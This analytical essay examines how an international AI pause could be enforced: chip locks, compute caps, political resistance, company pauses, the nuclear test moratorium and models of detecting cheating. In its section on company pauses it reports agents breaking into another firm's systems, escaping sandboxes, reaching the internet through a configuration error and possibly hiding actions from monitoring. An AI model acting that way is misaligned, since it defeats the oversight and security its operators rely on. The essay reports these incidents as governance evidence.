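However, the halt would not be immediate. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection does not shut down a data centre. A cluster of 100,000 H100s with three days left on its licences could do another 2.6 × 10^25 operations, or 26 times the MIRI cap. Locks could interrupt a frontier run that takes months, but enforcing a low cap on a large cluster would require licences that last only an hour or two.

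The number of signatures a chip needs determines how many states must refuse to sign before it stops. If five states hold keys and the chip needs all five signatures, any one state can stop it. If it needs only three, three states must refuse. Suppose each state has a 2% chance each month of withholding its signature over an unrelated quarrel. Within a year, such quarrels have about a 70% chance of stopping the chips if all five signatures are needed, and about a 0.1% chance if only three are. But with the three-signature lock, a single government with a well-founded fear can't stop the chips either.

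Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss two opposite arrangements for deciding when chips can be disabled. In the first, each bloc of states has a veto over the others' chips, which would let countries that are behind in AI bargain with the leaders to slow down or share technology. They don't expect states to use the veto often. A simple veto would stop everything the chips are doing, including harmless work, and one that applied only to new kinds of training run would be much harder to build. In the second arrangement, a licence from any one major state is enough to keep chips running, so only a consensus could disable them. That protects against abuse, but it can't enforce a pause on a major state, which would license its own chips.

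### Whether a lock removes the temptation to cheat

Aarne and Petrie model a race between two blocs and conclude that even a 10% chance of catastrophe could be enough to keep both in an agreement. A simplified version gives a similar result. Suppose winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as preserving the present balance of power, while losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing. The bloc that breaks the agreement first has a 75% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is *q*, breaking the agreement is worth 1.125 × (1 − *q*), compared with 1 for keeping it. Breaking it is therefore the better choice only if *q* is below about 11%.

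A lock could deter even a government that does not believe the warnings. If it reduced a cheat's chance of winning to less than two-thirds, cheating would not be worthwhile even for a bloc that saw no danger.

But a lock could also increase that chance. If one state secretly learned how to bypass the security blocks, it could unlock its own chips and refuse to sign its rivals' licences, leaving their chips locked. The mutual veto would then help the cheat. Aarne and Petrie favour developing locks, but they raise a similar danger for chips that enforce jointly agreed rules. They think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable, because each side could resume development as soon as it caught the other cheating.

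### How much of this hardware exists

No chip with Petrie's security blocks exists yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists hardware off-switches, remote disablement, licences enforced by hardware and on-chip counting of operations among the mechanisms that still require research and development. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it would take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could withstand a capable state secretly trying to break them. Manufacturers would then need more time to produce the chips or modify old ones.

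Ten thousand security blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. But Petrie designed the system mainly to resist a secret project with about a billion dollars and no state behind it. He treats a government openly trying to unlock chips in its possession as a more ambitious case. A government whose largest cluster had just been halted by a rival would be in that position.

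A weaker lock might be available sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that some existing chips could support licences within a year with a change to their firmware, the basic software that controls them. The H100 appears to have the necessary security features. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how a chip could shut down or run more slowly when its licence ran out. Physical attacks could defeat a firmware lock, although attacking thousands of chips reliably might be difficult and expensive. Scher and colleagues point out that an owner whose chips nobody has located could defeat it more easily by not installing the update. The MIRI draft therefore starts with human inspectors, and Finke assumes that states will not be able to switch off one another's chips.

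### Why a fixed cap weakens

Even a cap that everyone obeyed would allow more capable models each year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. If methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a run of 10^24 operations can achieve what took 10^24 × *g*^*t* operations at the start.

| Yearly improvement in methods | What the cap allows after one year | After two years | After five years |
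|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| 6 times | 6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^27 |
| 10 times | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^29 |

Published estimates cover this whole range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year, from a 2024 study. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about 3 times, and adds that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that matched earlier ones using less computing power. Individual reductions range from 2 to 400 times, with a median of around 10 times a year, but the paper calls this method quite unreliable.

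Progress may also be much less steady than a yearly rate implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total gain of about 3,360 times over a ten-year period for which an earlier study had found 22,000 times. Measured on a logarithmic scale, 72% of the gain came from a single change, when the transformer, which underlies today's language models, replaced an older design. If the next such change arrives during a pause, a cap that has held for years could become far too high within months. Scher and colleagues share this worry, although they cite an estimate that the transformer brought a saving of only 7.2 times, compared with 352 times in *On the Origin*. Researchers have studied the transformer for years, and estimates of its effect still differ this widely, which is a good reason not to trust any forecast of the next such change.

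The cap would still slow progress considerably. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing power used in the largest training runs has been growing about 5 times a year. If methods also improve 3 times a year, the combined gain over two years is 225-fold. Under a fixed cap, only the methods improve, and the same gain would take almost five years. A fixed cap is in effect a form of pacing, and Finke is right that it would not pause AI development by itself.

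Delaying adoption also weakens the cap. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 operations based on the models and methods of August 2025. If training efficiency triples each year, a run of that size at the end of 2026 could match one that used about 4.3 × 10^24 operations in August 2025. That is slightly more than DeepSeek-R1 used, so the margin they built into the cap may already be gone.

### Keeping the cap from weakening

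The simplest remedy is to lower the cap on a schedule. If methods improve threefold each year, governments would divide the cap by three each year, from 10^24 operations to about 3.3 × 10^23 and then 1.1 × 10^23. After a little over four years, the cap would reach 10^22 operations, which sixteen H100s can perform in a week. If methods actually improved sixfold each year, the schedule would fall behind by another factor of two every year.

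A lower cap is also harder to enforce, since smaller clusters could break it. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, while finding clusters of 1,000 is uncertain and finding those below 100 may be quite difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise conclude that searching for hidden chips would fail sooner than tracking new ones or controlling monitored facilities. Lowering the cap can therefore gain a few years, but if methods keep improving, ordinary home computers will eventually be powerful enough to matter.

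The MIRI draft also restricts research, mainly because more efficient training would weaken a cap on computing power. It would ban or supervise work on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on training that could take place outside monitored facilities, and on better AI chips. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis could continue. If these restrictions reduced the yearly improvement in training efficiency from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.2, the cap would weaken by a factor of about 2.5 over five years instead of 243. But researchers can share ideas without moving any hardware, so this part of the agreement gives up much of the advantage of regulating something physical. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they would rather not do it.

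Al Ramiah and colleagues would use capability tests to decide when to lower the cap. If a model trained with 3 × 10^23 operations matched the scores of earlier models that took 10^24, the cap would fall accordingly. The governing body would not have to guess the rate of progress in advance. But it could lower the cap only after somebody had trained the more efficient model and let others test it, so it would need to keep the cap well below the level it considered dangerous. In the MIRI draft, the supervised runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would provide some of this information.

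These remedies work best together. Tests can measure how fast methods are improving, research restrictions can slow the improvement, and governments can lower the cap to offset the improvement that remains. Governments that wanted only a cap would have to accept that it would eventually stop working as methods improved, even with the treaty still in force.

### What a limit on training misses

A limit on training does not cover inference, the computing done when people use a finished model. Scher and colleagues want to preserve harmless uses, and they note that in 2025 training needed much faster connections between chips than inference did. Inspectors could therefore slow the connections so that a data centre could run old models but not train new ones. The draft assumes that old models can't contribute much to building superintelligence. That was reasonable in August 2025, but it is less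 so now that Anthropic's model writes most of the company's code. A state with more chips could run more AI systems as researchers and find better training methods while obeying the limit. To prevent that, inspectors would need to know what the models were working on.

Developers could also spread training across many sites. Twenty-five sites with sixteen H100s each could together reach 10^24 operations in about a month, with chips costing about $12.5 million in total. The MIRI draft forbids this by treating chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but no single site would look suspicious. Slow connections between sites used to make such training impractical, but Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research from Google DeepMind that achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

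A counter in each chip would not catch this either, because every chip could stay below its own limit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that supervises it. In the version Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, this processor would attach a receipt to each result it passed on, recording how much computing was used to produce that result. Adding up the receipts would give the total for the finished model, however many sites had contributed. Early versions of these devices might not be fully secure.

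Chips already sold would have no such device. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and identified facilities containing 15% of them. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Most of these chips are probably in ordinary use, and Epoch was looking only for large facilities. But if somebody hid 1% of the 4.5 million, and each was about as fast as an H100, those 45,000 chips could do more than 10^26 operations in a month, over 100 times what the MIRI cap allows.

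The MIRI draft gives governments 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit. Scher and colleagues argue that old chips will still matter even if new ones soon outnumber them, because a hidden cluster can train the same model no matter how many chips are inspected elsewhere.

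## The case that no device will hold

A chip lock, treaty or contract does nothing until somebody with enough power adopts it. Sceptics doubt that anyone will. Some point to governments that refuse, some argue that a full pause would be a mistake even if everyone joined, and others think the companies' conditional promises are so easy to make that they mean nothing.

### The governments that matter refuse

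President Trump, who had already dismissed the need for guardrails, vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. No treaty can bind the United States without him, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to pass a law over his veto. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. But Trump's term runs until January 2029. In June 2026, Gordon Goldstein wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that recursive self-improvement was perhaps two years away. If he is right, it would arrive before a more willing president could take office.

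David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, argued on 13 September that Anthropic and OpenAI don't need the government in order to slow down. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he wrote that the two companies have a duopoly at the frontier and claim that their lead is widening. If their unreleased models frighten them, he wrote, they should "go ahead" and slow down. He thought they also had selfish reasons to do so, since a damaging cyberattack would expose them to enormous product-liability claims and customers dislike models that behave unpredictably. If they refuse to slow down without the regulations they prefer, he would conclude that they want regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to keep rivals out.

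Sacks had made that charge before. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports his prediction that a regulatory agency would make models wait in long queues for approval and handicap the United States against China, which would not accept the same limits. (The DMV is the American office that licenses drivers.) Sacks also told CBS News that fear of AI "is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

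According to Kahn, Amodei answers the capture charge by saying that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. These exemptions protect small start-ups but do less for a company trying to catch up with Anthropic. As Tech Trenches points out, that company would have to pay for the same tests and evaluators with a fraction of the money. So the charge has some merit, but a rule can help the company that proposed it and still be a good rule. Kahn compares such rules to food-safety law, which probably suits the big restaurant chains best, though San Francisco still has more than 3,000 places to eat.

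"Go ahead" is a fair challenge to a company that says it can't slow down for even a few weeks. It is a weaker challenge when the pause is long, because two companies can stop only themselves. Other American developers are close behind, and Amodei says that Chinese models rarely trail by more than six to twelve months. If so, another developer would probably take the lead during a two-company pause lasting a year.

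Sacks thinks China is "very unlikely to join a global agreement". Goldstein agrees, and believes Beijing is interested in safeguards largely as a way to reduce the American lead. They may be right, but the texts the two governments published in September contain no offer of a mutual limit, so Beijing has not had the chance to refuse one. Meanwhile, each government can justify refusing a limit by saying it expects the other to refuse.

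### A pause that its supposed beneficiaries don't want

Even a perfect agreement would fail if the people asked to sign it thought pausing was wrong. In November Amodei gave three reasons for calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

If China verifiably stopped too, only the benefits of AI and Amodei's belief in its safety would count against pausing. Suppose losing control of AI would be as bad as going without its benefits for 50 years. A one-year global pause would then be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of losing control by more than two percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 1% would reject the pause even if it removed the danger entirely, while someone who puts it at 20% would accept a pause that removed more than a tenth of it. Amodei thinks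 the right choices can make the risks "very small", and this belief matters more to his conclusion than anything China does.

Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes it, or why he expects to notice in time if it is false. Anthropic's risk report partly supports the second complaint. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as "less confident" in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability.

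Amodei also thinks that a leading company can influence its rivals to adopt safer practices. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic would lose some of this influence if it paused alone and fell behind. A pause that included every company would leave their order roughly unchanged, so this is not an objection to a coordinated pause. Amodei concedes that a company in second place can also influence its rivals, though less strongly, and that staying in front speeds up the whole field.

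In September, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary and cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate* quotes his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, as saying that alignment "can be the gating factor for scaling" as Meta nears the frontier. On this view, each developer should slow down when its own model requires it, but each company must then judge its own model while a rival is gaining on it.

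Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed slowing down at all. He advised companies to "run as fast as you can" at a San Francisco conference where Amodei had repeated his call, according to the Guardian report in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia has a commercial interest, since it sells the chips that the companies run on, but Huang's opposition is still a problem for any device based on hardware, which would be much easier to build with Nvidia's cooperation.

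### A promise that may never fall due

A different objection to Anthropic's June text is that a promise to pause if every serious rival also pauses commits a company to nothing when it is sure that one of them won't. Tech Trenches called the promise "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will."

The expected cost of a conditional promise is the chance that the condition comes true multiplied by the cost of keeping the promise. If Anthropic put the chance at 1% and the cost of a long pause at $20 billion, the promise would have an expected cost of $200 million. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November raised $81 billion, so the promise would have covered its expected cost if a reputation for responsibility had increased the proceeds by about 0.25%. The 1% chance and the $20 billion cost are illustrative, and nobody has shown that the promise increased the proceeds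 at all, but an insincere company could still have found it worth making.

Several critics read the June text this way. *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, in Scientific American, quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who didn't think the text was "a genuine call to slow down". He put the chance of a slowdown at zero and said that, even leaving China aside, Elon Musk would never agree. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech complained of a "hype train", and Sam Altman reportedly dismissed the text as marketing. By September, however, both Altman and Musk were saying that AI development needs to slow down, though Giansiracusa may still be right about what Musk will do.

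Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic's warnings keep appearing close to product launches and financing events. It cites the June text, which followed the filing for the listing, and the September essay, which appeared ten days before a new model. The author admits he can't prove anyone planned this. The dates are weak evidence, because Anthropic had so many launches and filings in 2026 that almost any warning would have appeared close to one.

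Besides working on verification, Anthropic promised to spend the following months discussing a coordinated slowdown with governments, researchers and rivals, which could help bring about its own condition. A company counting on the condition to fail would be foolish to do this well, because success would raise the 1% chance that it has to slow down. We can therefore judge Anthropic's sincerity partly by how much of this work it does. Another test is what the companies gave up when nobody had promised to match them.

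### What OpenAI and Anthropic actually stopped

Both companies slowed some of their work between July and November 2026. Much of the slowed work was reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | From July, until each kind of work met new security rules |
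| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Parts of the development and release of Astra | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some |
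| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | No duration given |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI's first pauses followed the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also feared that Astra had dangerous hacking abilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that some research resumed fairly quickly under tighter controls, and smaller training runs and tests continued while the largest run waited. Four days after restarting that run, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it would release Astra soon, though it was holding back some smaller experimental runs.

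OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found ways out, which the company says it closed before resuming training. In an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, had also found weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the two groups had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

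Anthropic paused some training in the summer after its models took unauthorised actions during tests. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. The company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and its product teams had stopped developing new features for a time. It disclosed this about two weeks after saying that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Anthropic kept releasing products through the autumn, including a new Claude model on 22 September and two more on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches.

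Neither company has quantified how much its restraint set it back. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it monitors. Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because competitors are so close, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, losing six full weeks of work would mean losing as much progress on such tasks as Anthropic made in about twelve weeks the year before. But Anthropic delayed only pretraining and continued its other work.

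Earlier in the year Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", which would make it a larger sacrifice than the November delay.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that same day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the essay.

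### Does restraint after an accident show readiness to sign?

OpenAI presents its summer pause as a safety commitment put into action. The pause does count against the claim that no developer will slow down while its rivals continue. OpenAI stopped work without asking Anthropic to do the same, while Anthropic was publicly saying it had no need to pause.

But Sacks's explanation fits the same facts. A company whose agents break into other firms' systems can expect lawsuits and worried customers, so it has commercial reasons to repair its training environments before continuing. It may also have to reassure its staff. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told Axios that without the pause even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would make such repairs too, because they help it whatever its rivals do.

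A binding agreement would be more demanding. It could require a developer to stop even when its own models seemed to be behaving well, to let an outsider confirm that it had stopped, and to resume only when someone else agreed. In 2026 the companies decided all of this themselves. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down" (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

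The November delay is better evidence because, Amodei says, no incident prompted it. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It still believes the company moved something, because Anthropic's October prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there carries legal risk.

A rough calculation shows how far all this should move an observer who thinks a company is equally likely to sign or refuse a binding agreement. If 90% of companies that would sign, and 70% of those that wouldn't, would pause after an accident like July's, seeing the pause raises the observer's estimate that the company would sign from 50% to only 56%. If 40% of the willing and 20% of the unwilling would later delay a model with no accident to prompt them, seeing that delay as well raises the estimate to 72%. Other observers will choose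 other numbers, but a pause that nearly any company would have made is weak evidence that this company would sign.

The pauses do show that a company can hold back alone for a few weeks without being ruined, so a short pause may have the same advantage as pacing in the assurance game.

### When three rivals stopped without a treaty

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 counts against the sceptics' expectation that governments will keep refusing to pause. During the 1956 US presidential campaign, Adlai Stevenson proposed ending hydrogen-bomb tests, and President Eisenhower rejected the idea. Two years later, Eisenhower offered to stop all nuclear testing. Radioactive fallout had alarmed the public, and his scientific advisers had concluded that a test ban would serve American interests.

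On 31 March 1958, just after finishing a large series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union became the first to announce that it would stop testing, but it reserved the right to resume if the United States and Britain did not stop too. They continued, and it resumed in September. By then, experts from both sides had met in Geneva and agreed on a network of monitoring stations that could detect most explosions above about five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for a year from 31 October, when treaty negotiations would begin, if the Soviet Union did the same. Britain made a similar offer.

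His offer named the rival, the starting date and the duration, none of which appeared in Anthropic's June text. The starting date led to a rush of testing beforehand, as such dates usually do. The United States carried out more than 70 tests in 1958, more than in any earlier year, and continued until the day before the deadline. The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the first days of November. Eisenhower replied that this released the United States from its promise, but that it would hold off testing for the time being. Had he applied his condition strictly, the moratorium would have ended in its first week. Instead, all three countries stopped testing for almost 34 months, with no treaty and no inspectors.

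The promises weakened over time. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. The Soviet Union said it would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The treaty talks stalled over how many inspections each side would allow on its territory, and relations worsened after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane that May.

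At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded a bomb on 1 September and dozens more over the next two months, including the largest in history. A series of that size takes long preparation, so the Soviets must have done much of the work while the talks continued. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but needed until April 1962 to begin a large atmospheric series. President Kennedy said the country had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

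The treaty the three governments signed in August 1963 kept the parts of the ban that each could check from outside. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them to continue underground, where small explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, because the two sides had never agreed on inspections. It could take effect only once all three had ratified it, and it let a party withdraw on three months' notice. France and China never signed. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground.

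This history should make a sceptic less sure that a refusal is permanent, since Eisenhower reversed his within two years while the two sides remained bitter enemies. It is weaker evidence that an informal halt would last. The moratorium was also easier to accept than an AI pause would be. It involved only three governments, it began just after they had all gathered a lot of test data, and they could keep building bombs throughout. An AI pause would interrupt the work that the companies' future income depends on. Still, the moratorium lasted 34 months, about 24 times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay, and a halt of that length might be worth having even if somebody eventually broke it.

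### What would change a sceptic's mind

The clearest sign from governments would be an offer like Eisenhower's, in which the United States or China proposed a limit to the other, with a starting date and a duration. Another dialogue about risks and benefits would not be enough. Even an offer that was refused at first would matter, as the Soviet offer of March 1958 did.

Amodei could answer Mowshowitz's question about whether he would want a pause that includes everyone who matters. If he said yes, his objection would be about who participates, which a treaty or contract can address. If he said no, as Mowshowitz expects, other developers would know not to design a full pause around Anthropic's consent. Amodei's promise to stop if he ever loses his belief in safe AI would be worth more if he said which test result or incident would change his mind.

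Sceptics who distrust easily made promises should be persuaded by actions that would be expensive for an insincere company, such as signing a contract that names the rivals and the starting date and is backed by a large forfeitable deposit. If all the named rivals signed and the remaining company still refused, the sceptics would have been right about that company.

Anthropic will have a smaller opportunity in January, when it decides whether its safety work is good enough to begin training the next model. It has said that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied. It could let its outside evaluators publish their judgement first, and agree to wait if they found the work inadequate. If Anthropic then waited while OpenAI kept training, it would be much harder to dismiss its promises as marketing.

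## Whether cheating would be seen in time

If the United States and China sign a pause, which sceptics doubt is politically possible, each government will have to keep judging whether the other is complying. Supporters expect inspectors to notice a secret training programme in time for the other side to react. Sceptics expect the news to come too late, as it did in 1961, when the Soviet Union had already prepared dozens of nuclear tests.

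An agreement deters breakout (a secret or sudden return to forbidden development) if others can detect it and respond before the cheat gains a decisive lead. If inspectors take five months to notice and the other country takes two more to restart its own programme, the agreement can withstand a cheat that needs a year to gain that lead, but not one that needs six months.

### How long a cheat would need

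Gan, who modelled three competing laboratories, also models two rival countries in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In the model, the follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances by doing its own research and by picking up methods the leader has already developed, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

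This is why a leader that stops can stay ahead for longer than its lead suggests. Suppose a follower is six months behind, a gap of 100 points, and keeps pace by gaining about 16.7 points a month, 13.3 from diffusion and 3.3 from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it closes 69 points of the gap in the first six months and takes another six to close the last 31.

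Gan works backward from the six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project to calculate that, if those figures hold, diffusion must supply about 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Both inputs are judgments, so the 81% is only as reliable as those judgments.

On these numbers, a leader could stop alone for a year. In the model, that lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a joint pause of the same length lowers it only slightly more, to 27%. The advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer. A 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7%, but only if the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If the second country carries on to the end anyway, the risk is 79%.

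A joint pause freezes the gap, but in Gan's model both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after a year of honest pausing therefore does its own research twice as fast as one that cheats on the first day. In the 100-point example, this cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about eight. Gan's full model, in which better AI also speeds up research, gives a catch-up time of 8.6 months after a one-year pause and 5.7 months after a two-year pause. Comparing the two countries' best AI systems would show no change, because neither system has improved.

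### What it costs to deter one

Gan gives an example that bears on whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one breaks out while the other keeps waiting, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the waiting country detects the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets 1 instead of 3.2.

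Let *q* be the chance of detection in time. Cheating is worth 3.2(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 3.2 − 2.2*q*, which falls below 2.5 once *q* is above 32%. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without catching most cheats. But at a detection rate of 32%, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, which may be more than a nervous government can accept.

The less time the follower needs, the faster inspectors must be able to uncover a secret programme, and the more inspections cost. If the follower needs a year, inspectors can deter it even if they would take 31 months on average to uncover the programme. If it needs half a year, they must be twice as fast. At the price Gan chose, deterring a follower that needs *w* months costs each country about 10.3/*w*. Each country gains 1.5 from pausing together instead of racing, so neither will pay more than that for inspections.

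| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of deterrence to each country | What remains of the gain of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain runs out 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower needs only 6.9 months. Until then, cooperation is possible but not assured, because two governments that expect the worst of each other can still race in the first month.

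### What moves the date

Month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring for illustration. He also assumes a 36-month pause, an instant restart after detection, no false alarms, and governments that care only about average outcomes. For the leader's own cheating, he simply assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond. Changing one input at a time gives very different dates:

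| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in an open race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower's time to respond also shrinks | 12.4 |
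| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| AI takes 36 months, not 18, to surpass human scientists | 19.1 |

The price of monitoring and the growth of computing power matter most. An agreement that limited new chips as well as training would directly slow that growth.

Gan's estimate of the cost of monitoring looks high. In his model, each country initially spends 0.86 on monitoring, more than the 0.8 it spends on developing the AI. Inspectors and cameras should cost a tiny fraction of what frontier AI costs, and even halving his estimate makes cooperation last until the pause is nearly over. But Gan counts only resources. A country that lets foreigners into its data centres also gives up secrets, and his estimate could be too low if it has to include that loss.

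Rivals that are more alike have less time to respond. According to figures in The Korea Times, China has about a fifth of America's AI computing capacity, and Finke estimates that Chinese models are about seven months behind. From these figures, and assuming no diffusion, Gan's formula gives a catch-up time of 9.6 months at the start and a last date to respond around month seven. Diffusion would make that date earlier.

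Greater danger from racing can also weaken deterrence. The payoffs above assume that a race ends in catastrophe 40% of the time. If the chance is 80%, as in Gan's scenario, a leader that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so inspections would not deter a follower that knows this. Safety research during the pause makes racing less deadly, so the leader's threat to race becomes believable after about six months. Cooperation is then possible, but only until month 10.4.

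The result also depends on what counts as a decisive lead. Gan treats the follower as having won once it passes the paused leader. But in his calibration, the leader surpasses human scientists first even if it pauses for all 36 months, because its research is so much faster. If only reaching that point first matters, the follower's cheating is not decisive, and the main danger is that the leader will cheat.

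### What inspectors could look at

In the model, inspectors uncover secret programmes at a certain rate. Whether they could do so in practice depends on what they are allowed to inspect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates how long each verification method would take to prepare, assuming a government might spend billions on evading it.

| Method | What it would catch | Time to prepare | What it would expose |
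|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Chips missing from declared sites | Under a year | How many chips a country has, and where |
| Site inspections, with cameras and guarded exits | Chips that someone has moved, added or altered | Under a year to count chips, up to two for guarded exits | The equipment and layout of each site |
| Repeating part of the declared work | A false account of what the chips did | Years, since it needs a data centre that both sides trust | Code and model weights, if security fails |
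| Measuring power use and data traffic | Training disguised as ordinary use | Possible soon, but easy to fool | Little, unless inspectors also see code |
| Interviews | Secret projects and forbidden research | Under a year | Anything the person knows |
| Whistleblowers | The same, including at undeclared sites | Under a year | Whatever the person chooses to tell |

Counting declared chips is the easy part of detecting cheating. If a site has declared 10,000 chips and 100 are gone, inspectors who look for 300 chosen at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, and they don't need to see any code. Keeping AI data centres away from military bases would reduce how much military activity inspectors see by accident.

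Showing what those chips are doing is harder. One approach is to account for their time. Ten thousand H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and a run of 10^24 operations, the cap in the MIRI draft, needs about 280,000 chip-hours. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of the site's chip-hours, or 99.6% at a site ten times as large. With a cap of 10^26 operations, the smaller site could not exceed the cap in a month even if all its chips worked on the run full time.

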